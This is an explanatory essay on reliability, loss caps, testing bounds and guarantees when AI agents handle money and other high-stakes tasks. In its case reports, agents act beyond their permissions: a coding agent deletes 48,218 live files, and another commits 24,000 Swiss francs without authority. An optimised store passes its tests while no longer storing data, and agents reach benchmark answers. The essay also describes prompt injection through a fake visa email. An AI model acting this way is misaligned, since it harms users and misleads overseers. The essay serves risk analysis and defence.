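# Reliability and guarantees when high-stakes tasks are delegated to AI agents

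## What users want guaranteed when they delegate to an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its outputs take effect as actions. For example, a chatbot can recommend a hotel, but an agent can also book it. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software passes it to a travel site or a bank. The reply comes back as text, which the model reads before writing its next request. This cycle repeats until the job ends or something stops it. Many of these requests, usually called tool calls, only fetch information. Others are consequential actions, which change something outside the agent, such as moving money, deleting a file or sending a message.

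Delegating a task to an agent means handing over authority as well as work. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish delegation from merely splitting a job into parts because delegation also assigns responsibility and makes someone accountable for the outcome. In practice, the authority is a card number, a password, write access to a folder, or permission to send email in the user's name. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) that an agent with more authority can finish more without help but can also do more damage. Legal responsibility stays with whoever deploys the agent, according to Munday (2026) in *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog.

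The failure probability is the chance that a task or action goes wrong. It means little without a stated distribution of tasks, because an agent that mishandles one routine invoice in a thousand may mishandle one in twenty when the invoices are in an unfamiliar language. Severity is the size of the loss when a failure happens. Some failures are ordinary mistakes, while others come from prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in content the agent reads, which the model may follow as if the user had given them. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an agent arranging a family's trip. It downloads the latest emails, one of which, supposedly from the visa office, asks for the passport to be sent to an unfamiliar address. The agent's next tool call tries to send it there.

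### Why access comes before the check

Someone who orders a slide deck from an agent can check the slides before using them, and loses only a fee and some time if they are bad. But an agent exchanging currency needs access to the user's money first, and nobody can see what rate it got until the trade has gone through. Coding agents similarly need access to the codebase, and booking agents need the user's card, because the user is paying them to act. The user's exposure is the money, data or permissions that an agent can damage before anyone can check its work.

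How much the exposure matters depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues list several relevant characteristics, including how bad a failure would be, how easily someone can verify the result, and whether anyone can undo it. A machine can check a mathematical proof, but open-ended research needs either a trusted worker or expensive oversight. They class sent emails, executed trades and deleted databases as irreversible, whereas a user can still discard an email draft. A person could approve every action in advance, but Ciliberto and colleagues object that this defeats much of the purpose of delegating.

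### The guarantee gap

Before giving an AI agent a bank login, a user wants to know what will happen to the money, but developers can only say how often things go well. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) calls this difference the "guarantee gap". Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, quotes the paper's first author, Wenyue Hua of Microsoft Research, as saying that "probability is not a guarantee." Alignment and robustness methods provide probabilistic reliability by making failure less likely, while people with a lot at stake often need enforceable assurance about the outcome before they delegate.

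Developers can offer users a failure rate, but not the guarantee they want. The paper attributes this gap to randomness, arguing that language models are inherently stochastic, so no training procedure can remove every failure. But even a model that always gave the same output to the same input would fail on some inputs, and nobody can list those inputs in advance, so its developer could not offer a guarantee either.

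The paper proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of settlement rules for agent jobs that combines escrow, collateral and underwriting. Two of its seven authors work for t54.ai and one for Virtuals ACP, and both firms build systems through which agents pay and get paid. In Crowdfund Insider's *Researchers Propose Agentic Risk Standard For AI Agent Transactions*, t54 says it exists to solve the problem of agents that fail "with someone's money". These authors would profit from the proposed solution, which is a reason to discount their account of the problem. But Munday, writing from a central bank's technology lab, describes the same mismatch from the payments side. Payment systems return the same result for the same input, and reconciliation, fraud controls and legal certainty depend on that, whereas an agent may word a request differently, take another route to its goal, or retry a payment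 in unexpected ways.

Hua and colleagues argue that when an AI agent edits code, files taxes, answers customers or trades, the loss from a failure can far exceed the price of the service.

Something close to the coding example seems to have happened. A developer asked a coding agent to make 11 repairs to programs that analyse historical stock-options data, and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. During the eleventh, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the agent cleared out a test environment containing 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another location, and followed them into the live files. It deleted 48,218 of those files in under two minutes, along with the stored history needed to restore them. The account rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the exact figures are somewhat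 uncertain.

In customer service, an agent can draw the company into a contract dispute by giving a wrong answer or making a promise nobody authorised. Individuals face the same risk. Știrile ProTV's Romanian news report *IA merge la cumpărături în locul nostru* retells a New York Times story about an American entrepreneur who asked an agent to find a chance to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While the entrepreneur slept, the agent negotiated and accepted a commitment to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, without authority to do so.

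Trading produces the most immediate losses. Lichtenberg imagines a user who tells an agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars by the end of the day. The agent misreads the parameters, makes an unauthorised bet with borrowed money, and loses the capital. Hua and colleagues use a $2 fee in their example of a currency exchange; at that price, the $10,000 would be 5,000 times what the user paid for the service. K99.1FM's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026), a story by the comparison site Finder, reports a real case in which a trading bot sent $250,000 instead of a small tip.

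Hua and colleagues treat tax filing in two incompatible ways. Their introduction warns that a filing error can bring penalties, audits, delayed refunds and legal disputes. But when they later sort jobs by exposure, they use tax filing as the example of a job where the user can lose no more than the fee. The introduction is more convincing, because the tax authority sets the penalty regardless of what the taxpayer paid the agent. A scheme that counts only the money handed to an agent will miss such losses, which come months later from a third party.

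### Preventing, capping and repaying

In September 2026, six banks, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, published principles for purchases by agents. According to the banks' summary, quoted in PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), consumers worry that an agent will buy the wrong thing, spend too much, or lose their money to a scam, and they do not know whether they are protected or whom to approach when something goes wrong. In NatWest's own interviews, reported in *Agentic Payments and the Rise of Delegated Commerce*, people also expected to be able to reverse what an agent has done.

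These worries call for different remedies, but people call all of them "guarantees". The word can mean prevention, where a certain action cannot happen. It can mean a loss bound, an amount that losses cannot exceed under stated assumptions, whatever the model does. It can also mean compensation, a promise that someone will pay after the loss.

Suppose a small firm has an agent pay a supplier's invoice for $400. The bank's software prevents the agent from paying anyone except that supplier, but it sets no useful bound on the firm's loss. The agent could add two zeros by mistake and send the supplier $40,000. If the supplier then goes bankrupt the next morning, the firm has lost most of that money and has no one to claim compensation from.

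Instead of restricting payees, the firm could give the agent a separate account with $500 in it and no overdraft. The money may go to a fraudster, and the firm will not get it back, but it cannot lose more than $500. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* recommends this kind of account to consumers. The account needs no insurer and no cooperation from the agent's maker. The firm could also let the agent use its main account freely, with an insurer that has agreed to refund wrong payments up to $10,000. Nothing then stops a wrong payment, and a $40,000 mistake leaves the firm $30,000 short even after the insurer has paid in full.

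One contract can contain all of these. In Ciliberto and colleagues' travel example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. Software called the Airlock sits between the agency's agent and the outside world. It releases the passport only to the designated consulate, so the call that followed the fake visa-office email fails even though the Airlock has not detected the injection. It caps travel commitments, including fees, at 2,000 EUR. It also holds the family's 300 EUR payment to the agency, which goes back to the family if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days run out.

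The refund covers the agency's payment but not the travel budget. If the visa falls through after the agent has booked the hotels, the family gets 300 EUR back but could still lose as much as 2,000 EUR. No payment can retrieve a passport copy once a fraudster has it, so only prevention helps there.

Compensation is also the hardest of these to get at present. Kiplinger's article compares an agent to a person to whom the customer has lent a credit card. If that person buys the wrong thing, the bank still treats the purchase as authorised. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* takes the same view of American bank accounts under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. American Express may become an exception. Fortune (2026) reported that on 14 April 2026 the company announced protection for erroneous purchases by registered agents. The company's page,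 *The next generation of commerce*, describes this protection as a future offering with conditions. The agent must have sent American Express a statement of what the customer wanted, authenticated by the customer, and the customer must first try to return the goods where possible. American Express may refuse a claim if the request was subjective, such as for the "best" of something, and it can change the terms at any time.

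### What each guarantee takes for granted

Guarantees that prevent harm or limit losses also rest on assumptions, which are easier to miss than written conditions. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) show that some of these assumptions remain even after a formal mathematical proof. A proof can establish that a program meets its written requirements in every situation allowed by a model of its surroundings, but not that the requirements capture what people wanted or that the model resembles the real world. They call the first problem the requirement gap and the second the model gap.

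Krentsel and colleagues' best example is an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that returns whatever value a client has saved under a name. The agent achieved a sixfold speedup and the new version passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The test values were predictable, so the program regenerated them on demand. Nobody had specified that a store must keep what clients put in it, and the test data did not resemble real data. The researchers argue that in an open, changing world, nobody can generally certify that either gap has been closed.

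The invoice example has the same weak points. A rule that permits one payee fails if someone typed in the wrong account number. The $500 bound holds only if the bank refuses overdrafts and software keeps the agent out of the firm's other accounts. The refund depends on the payer still having money when the claim arrives. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that an underwriter, the party that takes on the risk for a fee, becomes insolvent if it underestimates that risk.

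Still, these assumptions concern a bank, some software and a company's balance sheet, all of which people know how to examine. The parties to the travel contract must trust a small proof checker, the Airlock's open code and the descriptions of what each tool does. None of these depends on the agent. Ciliberto and colleagues stress that engineers can therefore justify that trust once and reuse the justification for any agent operating under the same conditions. To trust a model to ignore a fake email from the visa office, however, they need fresh evidence for every new model.

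So it makes sense to judge any protection by what it guarantees, what it assumes, and how much useful work it prevents. An agent allowed to pay only one supplier cannot pay a new one, and an agent given $500 cannot settle a $600 invoice, even if the invoice is correct. Tomašev and colleagues note that for high-consequence tasks in critical fields, rigorous monitoring and assurance may cost so much that it is cheaper to give the job to a human.

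## Why a lower failure probability does not cap the loss

Suppose an agent controls an account holding $50,000 and, once in 10,000 tasks, makes a mistake that empties it. The expected loss is the probability of failure multiplied by the average loss per failure, which comes to $5 per task. If the developer reduces the failure rate to one in 100,000 tasks, the expected loss falls to 50 cents. The largest possible loss is still $50,000, because it depends only on how much money the agent can access.

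People rarely delegate just one task. If each task fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n tasks is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Over 1,000 tasks, this agent has a 9.5% chance of emptying the account, compared with about 1% for the safer version. That is a big improvement, but if the safer version does empty the account, the user loses just as much.

Risk managers in finance use standard measures for losses like this. Value at risk (VaR) at the 95% level is the smallest amount that the loss has at least a 95% chance of staying at or below. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), or tail loss, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The table gives both for a run of 1,000 tasks, assuming the work stops once the money runs out.

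| Agent | Chance of a failure | Expected loss | 95% VaR | 95% CVaR | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 account, fails once in 10,000 tasks | 9.5% | $4,758 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $50,000 account, fails once in 100,000 tasks | 1.0% | $498 | $0 | $9,950 | $50,000 |
| $500 account, fails once in 10,000 tasks | 9.5% | $48 | $500 | $500 | $500 |

For the safer model, the 95% VaR drops to zero because a failure has less than a 5% chance of happening. Someone who looked only at that number would wrongly think there was nothing to lose. CVaR is better because it averages the losses in the worst 5% of cases. About a fifth of those cases are total losses and the rest cost nothing, so the average is $9,950. But CVaR still depends on the failure probability, so anyone who underestimates the probability also underestimates CVaR. Only the last column stays correct when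 the probability estimate is wrong.

If the original model is left unchanged but given access to only $500, it fails just as often, but its expected loss is a tenth of the safer model's with the full account. The cap has to cover everything the agent can access over the whole period. With a limit of $500 per payment, the agent can still empty a $50,000 account in a hundred payments. If the owner tops up a $500 account after each loss, the maximum total loss also rises by $500 each time.

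### What makes the picture worse

A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each one can fail. An agent that gets 99.9% of its actions right has an 18% chance of making at least one mistake in a job with 200 actions. This figure overstates the danger when the agent can notice and repair the mistake, but not when the mistake is a payment that nobody can reverse.

The formula also assumes that agents fail independently, which is a poor assumption for copies of the same model. Suppose one agent checks another's work, and each misses one error in 100. Multiplying the two rates suggests that only one error in 10,000 gets past both, but agents running on the same model may well miss the same errors. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which same-model agents often failed together, so multiplying their reliabilities gave misleading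 results. In some hierarchies of agents, longer chains of delegation also led to more unauthorised actions, even when the agents completed more of their tasks.

So far, every failure has been assumed to cost the same, but agent losses may well be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few failures cause most of the damage. If 99 failures in 100 cost $10 and the other costs $50,000, the mean severity is about $510. But someone who examines 50 failures has a 60% chance of seeing only $10 ones, and will probably conclude that the agent's mistakes are cheap. In a more extreme case, where the chance of a loss larger than x shrinks only in proportion to 1/x, the mean severity is infinite, and so is the expected loss. Any cap on the loss the agent can cause makes both finite.

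*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as agents, partly on simulated airline customer service, and found that severe violations were rare. Its safety score is one minus the product of the violation probability and the mean severity, with a minor violation counting as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits severe violations in 1% of them. Most companies would much rather have the minor violations. The paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare catastrophes.

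A low failure rate does not limit the loss an attacker can cause, because the rate is an average over some distribution of inputs and an attacker can pick the worst one. If one email in a million would make the agent send its money away, honest correspondents will almost never write that email, but an attacker who finds it can send it to every agent running the model. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) considers a definition of safety under which dangerous inputs only have to be rare in expected use, and concedes that this definition is useless against a malicious actor. The paper also considers measuring how hard a dangerous input is to construct, but then the number of candidates to check grows exponentially with the difficulty.

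Making a model safer may barely slow such an attacker down. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one with weight α. Each sentence of a prompt written in the ill-behaved component's style makes that component more likely, until it dominates. The paper proves that a prompt of (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences is enough, where β measures how different the components are and ε sets how closely the model must end up matching the ill-behaved one. Because the length depends on the logarithm of 1/α, making the ill-behaved component ten times rarer adds only (log 10)/β sentences, which is less than half a sentence for the β values of 5 to 20 that the paper estimates for Llama models.

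The theorem assumes that α is above zero, the model's weights stay fixed, and the two components are clearly distinct. The experiments measured traits such as agreeableness in Llama 2, an old model, using specially trained stand-ins for the components. Given these limits, the half-sentence figure is not a reliable estimate for a current agent with a bank login, but it illustrates how a developer could cut a failure rate tenfold while making attacks hardly any harder.

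### Is randomness to blame?

Hua and colleagues attribute the guarantee gap to randomness. Language models usually pick each word at random from the likely candidates, but on many models developers can set temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero. Rabanser and colleagues did so wherever a model allowed it and ran every task five times. The results still varied, which they attribute to causes such as arithmetic rounding and changing server load. In principle, engineers could remove that variation too.

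An agent can fail without any randomness in its behaviour, and randomness alone does not cause a failure. A deterministic agent that reads 03/04 as 4 March, when the supplier meant 3 April, would get the payment date wrong every time. An agent could choose between two approved suppliers by flipping a coin and never pay a fraudster, as long as the bank refuses to pay anyone else.

Whether an agent is random or deterministic makes no difference in theory. Franco and Gershenson point out that anyone can rewrite a random agent as a deterministic one that receives its coin flips as extra input. The unknown is then which combinations of prompt and coin flips end in disaster.

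Nobody can write down everything an agent should do and then verify its behaviour over all inputs. Even with a perfect specification, brute-force checking would be infeasible. Franco and Gershenson consider an agent whose context, the record it reads before each action, holds L entries with B + 1 possible values each. A verifier that can run the agent but not look inside it must make at least (B + 1)^L + L − 1 queries to be right about every such agent. With 100 entries and two possible values each, that is about 10^30 queries, which would take roughly 40 trillion years at a billion queries per second.

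Inspecting an agent's internals doesn't help verify it in the worst case. Verification is then provably PSPACE-complete, so no known method is always fast. Particular agents may still be easy to verify, especially if someone designed them to be.

### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Several papers prove the stronger claim that perfect behaviour or perfect checking is impossible. These proofs depend heavily on their assumptions, so the papers' alarming titles can mislead.

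*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines a hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a function that gives the one correct answer to every input. Its proof lists all the models and all the inputs. It then chooses a correct answer to input 1 that differs from model 1's answer, a correct answer to input 2 that differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one input, whatever its training data. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs. The proof treats each model as a fixed function, so it doesn't involve chance.

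The proof defines the truth after the models are fixed, so it shows only that for any model there is some possible set of facts that the model would get wrong. It doesn't show that the model will mishandle a bank transfer in the world as it is.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and strengthen it, but deny that it explains any practical failure. Infinitely many inputs can have a tiny total probability. For example, a model that fails on every message longer than a million words fails on infinitely many inputs, but hardly anyone would notice. They prove that a developer with enough good training data, and some knowledge of how long the inputs will be, can make the probability of a hallucination as small as desired. This is a good answer to the worry about infinitely many failures, but a small probability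 of hallucination does not cap the loss on the $50,000 account.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) object in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model can decline to answer. A program that answers only from a calculator and a database of known questions, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. In their view, errors are inevitable only for base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have had no further training. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear just once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Further training could teach the model to abstain, but most benchmarks give no credit for it, so developers end up rewarding guesses.

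"Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, with one point for a correct answer and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. By the same rule, an agent that could earn $2 or lose $10,000 on a currency exchange should act only when it is more than 99.98% sure. Current models probably cannot judge their confidence that precisely. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matches their success rate better than before, but on a set of general assistant tasks, they had not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures.

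Most of the proofs about alignment go back to the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves that no set of machine-checkable rules can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. His example is a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when he wrote in November 2026. Watching it run for a million steps without opening the safe would not show that it is harmless.

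Researchers disagree about how far this applies. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) agrees that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, and derives this from Rice's theorem, a generalisation of the halting problem. But it argues that engineers can build provably aligned systems from proven operations, provided that the systems always stop. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) replies that such a proof covers one fixed system and may not hold once that system modifies itself. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) denies that Rice's theorem settles in general whether traits such as being moral or contained are decidable.

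None of this rules out a $500 cap. Franco and Gershenson prove that no automatic guardrail can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one and nothing else, but a guardrail that also blocks some harmless programs is still possible. A bank that refuses every payment above $500 will refuse some good ones, but it doesn't have to predict what the agent will do. Blocking some harmless programs is no longer enough if the agent may also use an approved tool that runs arbitrary code, because the agent can then give that tool a dangerous program as data.

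Pérez-Acle gives no probability of harm, and his simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that the obstruction in his result comes from adversarial programs and rarely from typical ones. This offers little reassurance where adversaries exist. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, it can be computationally infeasible for a filter outside the model to catch harmful prompts or outputs.

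### Aviation, employees and acceptable risk

Aviation is the best argument against worrying about the maximum loss. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration targets one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. People fly even though that target does not cap the loss from a crash.

The objection holds when failures are rare enough. If the agent emptied its $50,000 account once in a billion tasks, a run of 1,000 tasks would carry a one-in-a-million chance of failure and an expected loss of five cents. Almost anyone would accept that risk, and a cap would hardly be worth the effort.

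But a failure rate like that applies only under the conditions for which it was established. Rabanser and colleagues report that regulators require flight-critical software to run deterministically and sensors to be tested in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. Pan and colleagues argue that any reliability claim needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions, and evidence for the exact configuration in use. If a developer changes an agent's model, prompt or tools, the old evidence may no longer apply. The operating conditions of an agent that reads email also include whatever strangers send it, and unlike turbulence, those messages can be designed to make it fail. It is also an open question whether testing can establish an aviation-like failure rate for an agent.

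No employer can prove that an accountant will never steal, so it would be unfair to reject agents merely because they might fail. But employers and clients don't rely on workers' good character alone. Hua and colleagues note that building contractors post performance bonds and that doctors, lawyers and accountants carry liability insurance. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted service account. One reason to be stricter with agents is that ten thousand copies of a model might all fall for the same email on the same afternoon, which would not happen with ten thousand accountants.

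A failure probability is enough when it is estimated under conditions like those of actual use and whoever bears the loss can afford it. A bank that runs the original agent once on each of 100,000 customer accounts, each holding $50,000, should expect about ten failures, costing $500,000 in total. It can cover them by charging $5 per task, plus a reserve for bad years. This works as long as the failures are independent and nobody is steering the agent towards them.

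A household with all its savings in one of those accounts can't spread a loss across many accounts. If the agent fails and the bank doesn't reimburse the household, it loses all its savings, however well the other 99,990 or so households did. The household should still prefer the safer model, but it should also keep most of its savings where the agent can't reach them.

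## What testing can establish about failure rates

The household's agent empties its account once in 10,000 tasks, but nobody knows a real agent's failure rate in advance, so the developer has to run the agent on test tasks and count the failures. When failures are this rare, the count will often be zero, which is easy to misread.

Suppose an agent fails each task with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. An agent with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. Its chance of completing 299 is just under 5%. By convention, statisticians rule out a failure rate if it would produce a clean run as long as the one observed less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out, called the 95% upper bound,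 is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, a developer therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 29,956 by exact calculation. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule when a side effect never appears in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. If none of 3,000 patients has a seizure, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. The 95% describes the method, meaning that a tester who always reports this bound will report one below the true rate at most 5% of the time.

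People often trust agents on far less evidence. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) considers a rule that lets an agent work unattended after ten clean approvals. Ten clean runs leave a failure rate as high as 25.9% possible, though that is an upper limit, not a forecast. Someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would put the chance of failure on the eleventh run at 1 in 12. If a person reviewed each run, rejected the bad ones and restarted the count after each rejection, the streak contains only runs the reviewer let through. It may then reflect the reviewer's skill more than the agent's, while the operator needs to know how often the agent fails when nobody is checking.

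Public test suites for harmful behaviour are also small. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A perfect score shows only that the rate of harmful responses is below about 1 in 174. The largest of the eight suites reviewed has 2,100 prompts, too few to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, though seven of the eight are large enough to rule out 1 in 100.

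A single failure considerably increases the number of trials needed. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing trained control policies, showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials if none fails, 77 if one does, and 132 if three do. For the payment agent, one failure raises the requirement from 30,000 trials to about 47,000. If the developer repairs the agent after the failure, the count restarts from zero because the repaired agent has no test record yet.

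Testing for several kinds of failure at once also takes more data. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that separate 95% bounds don't give a joint 95% guarantee. With 20 independent bounds, the chance that all of them hold could be as low as 36%. A simple correction is to divide the permitted 5% error by 20, but then the firm needs about 60,000 trials without a failure instead of 30,000.

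### Failure rates too low to test

A company could manage thirty thousand trials, which would cost $3,000 at ten cents each. But aviation's target is one catastrophe per billion flight hours. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling takes about three billion runs without a failure, which would cost $300 million at the same price.

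*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains why engineers gave up on using tests to show that software has an extremely low failure rate. It considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails. Seeing one failure would take an average of over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

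Butler and Finelli then asked whether testers could instead fix bugs and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, removing six bugs one by one cut the chance of failure per input from 98% to under 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

They found an exception for systems that run slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years. An agent that pays one invoice a day is closer to this case than to flight control. But a realistic agent task takes much longer than a tenth of a second, and someone also has to check whether the agent did it correctly.

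Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that better statistical methods won't help much because there is too little evidence. They give a formula for updating beliefs after a period without failures. If a tester starts out treating all failure rates as equally plausible, the formula gives an agent that has worked for 1,000 hours without failing a 99% chance of lasting another ten hours, but only a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000.

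Littlewood and Strigini quote the civil avionics standard in force when they wrote, which set no numerical target for software errors because its drafters didn't trust any method of estimating them. Certifiers relied on good engineering practice instead. Under British nuclear guidance, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so plant designers had to add separate safety mechanisms rather than depend on perfect software.

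Proof can reduce the amount of testing needed. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, symbolic reasoning proves that a program is correct on most inputs, and testers sample only from the rest. If the proof covers 99.9% of inputs, about three million clean runs on the remaining 0.1% are enough to meet the one-in-a-billion target. Nobody can do this for a whole language model, but a firm could handle routine invoices with ordinary, verified code and pass only the unusual ones to the agent.

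### How test evidence goes out of date

These bounds apply only to the version the developer tested. Pan and colleagues recommend keeping a written reliability case, which sets out the conditions and evidence behind a claim and lists the changes that trigger new tests. For an agent that learns from experience, they would treat each lasting change it makes to itself as a new version.

An agent that completes 1,000 tasks a day needs a month to complete 30,000 without a failure. If its developer updates the model every three weeks, no version reaches that total. The 95% bound doesn't carry over from one version to the next. The old version's results are reasonable grounds for expecting the new one to be better, and it may well be, but some updates reduce reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that in some large systems with a long history of fixes, the next fix was as likely to reduce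 reliability as to improve it.

The conditions of use can also change while the agent stays the same. Even rewording an instruction can affect the agent's performance, and Rabanser and colleagues measured the size of this effect.

### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work such as searching the web and reading files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from tau-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but an earlier audit found errors in 24 of them.

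Besides running every task five times, they tested five rewordings of each instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of data and tool interfaces. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and used another model, GPT-4o, to check for rule violations. From these results they calculated twelve scores between 0 and 1. The table gives the range of combined scores in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains.

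| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Lowest to highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used | 0.69–0.84 |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed formats, reworded instructions | 0.84–0.99 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a score combining the two | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 0.77–1.00 |

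Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. With five attempts at a task, the score is 1 if all succeed, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. The score is also 1 if all five fail, because the outcome was the same every time.

Two agents can both succeed on 60% of attempts but differ widely in consistency. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the others has a consistency score of 1, while one that succeeds three times out of five on every task scores 0.04. The first is much easier to work with because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

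On the tracker, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent would score 0.83 if it succeeded on four of five attempts at about a quarter of its tasks and got the same result every time on the rest. The least accurate agent, which succeeds 17% of the time, scores 0.80 because it fails so consistently. Five attempts also give a rough measurement. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt should score 0, but with five attempts it will average 0.2, because it sometimes gets the same result every time by luck.

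Calibration measures how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its owner can't tell from its confidence which results to check.

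The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness, and safety is a separate, hard requirement. An agent that averages 0.85 on those three dimensions and causes a catastrophe in one out of 100 tasks has a safety score of 0.99, so including safety would raise its average to 0.885.

The study's main finding is that overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. Calibration improved, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across all the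 models.

The claim of small gains depends partly on how the overall score is calculated. Most models were already close to the maximum for robustness to faults and changed formats, so a third of the averaged overall score had little room to rise. Predictability varies much more between agents, from 0.43 to 0.84. A buyer who mainly needs accurate confidence estimates would see more progress than the overall score suggests.

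The researchers also acknowledge limits to the study. It covers two benchmarks and uses only one scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, for each. A different scaffold could change the results, and the model that judges safety can make mistakes. The researchers didn't test deliberate attacks. They also found that agents could access the GAIA answers, for instance through a file in a folder the agent could open or through copies online. They closed these routes for the final version.

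The study is also too small to establish much about rare disasters. Five attempts at each of 26 airline tasks make 130 runs. Even if a model committed no severe violations in them, the upper bound on its rate of severe violations would be 2.3%, assuming that repeated attempts at the same task are independent. Counting each task only once raises the bound to almost 11%.

Princeton University's team added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 to its tracker after its first round of results. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Anthropic has since released Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, which the tracker doesn't cover, so it is unclear whether the pattern still holds.

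### Guarantees about the average

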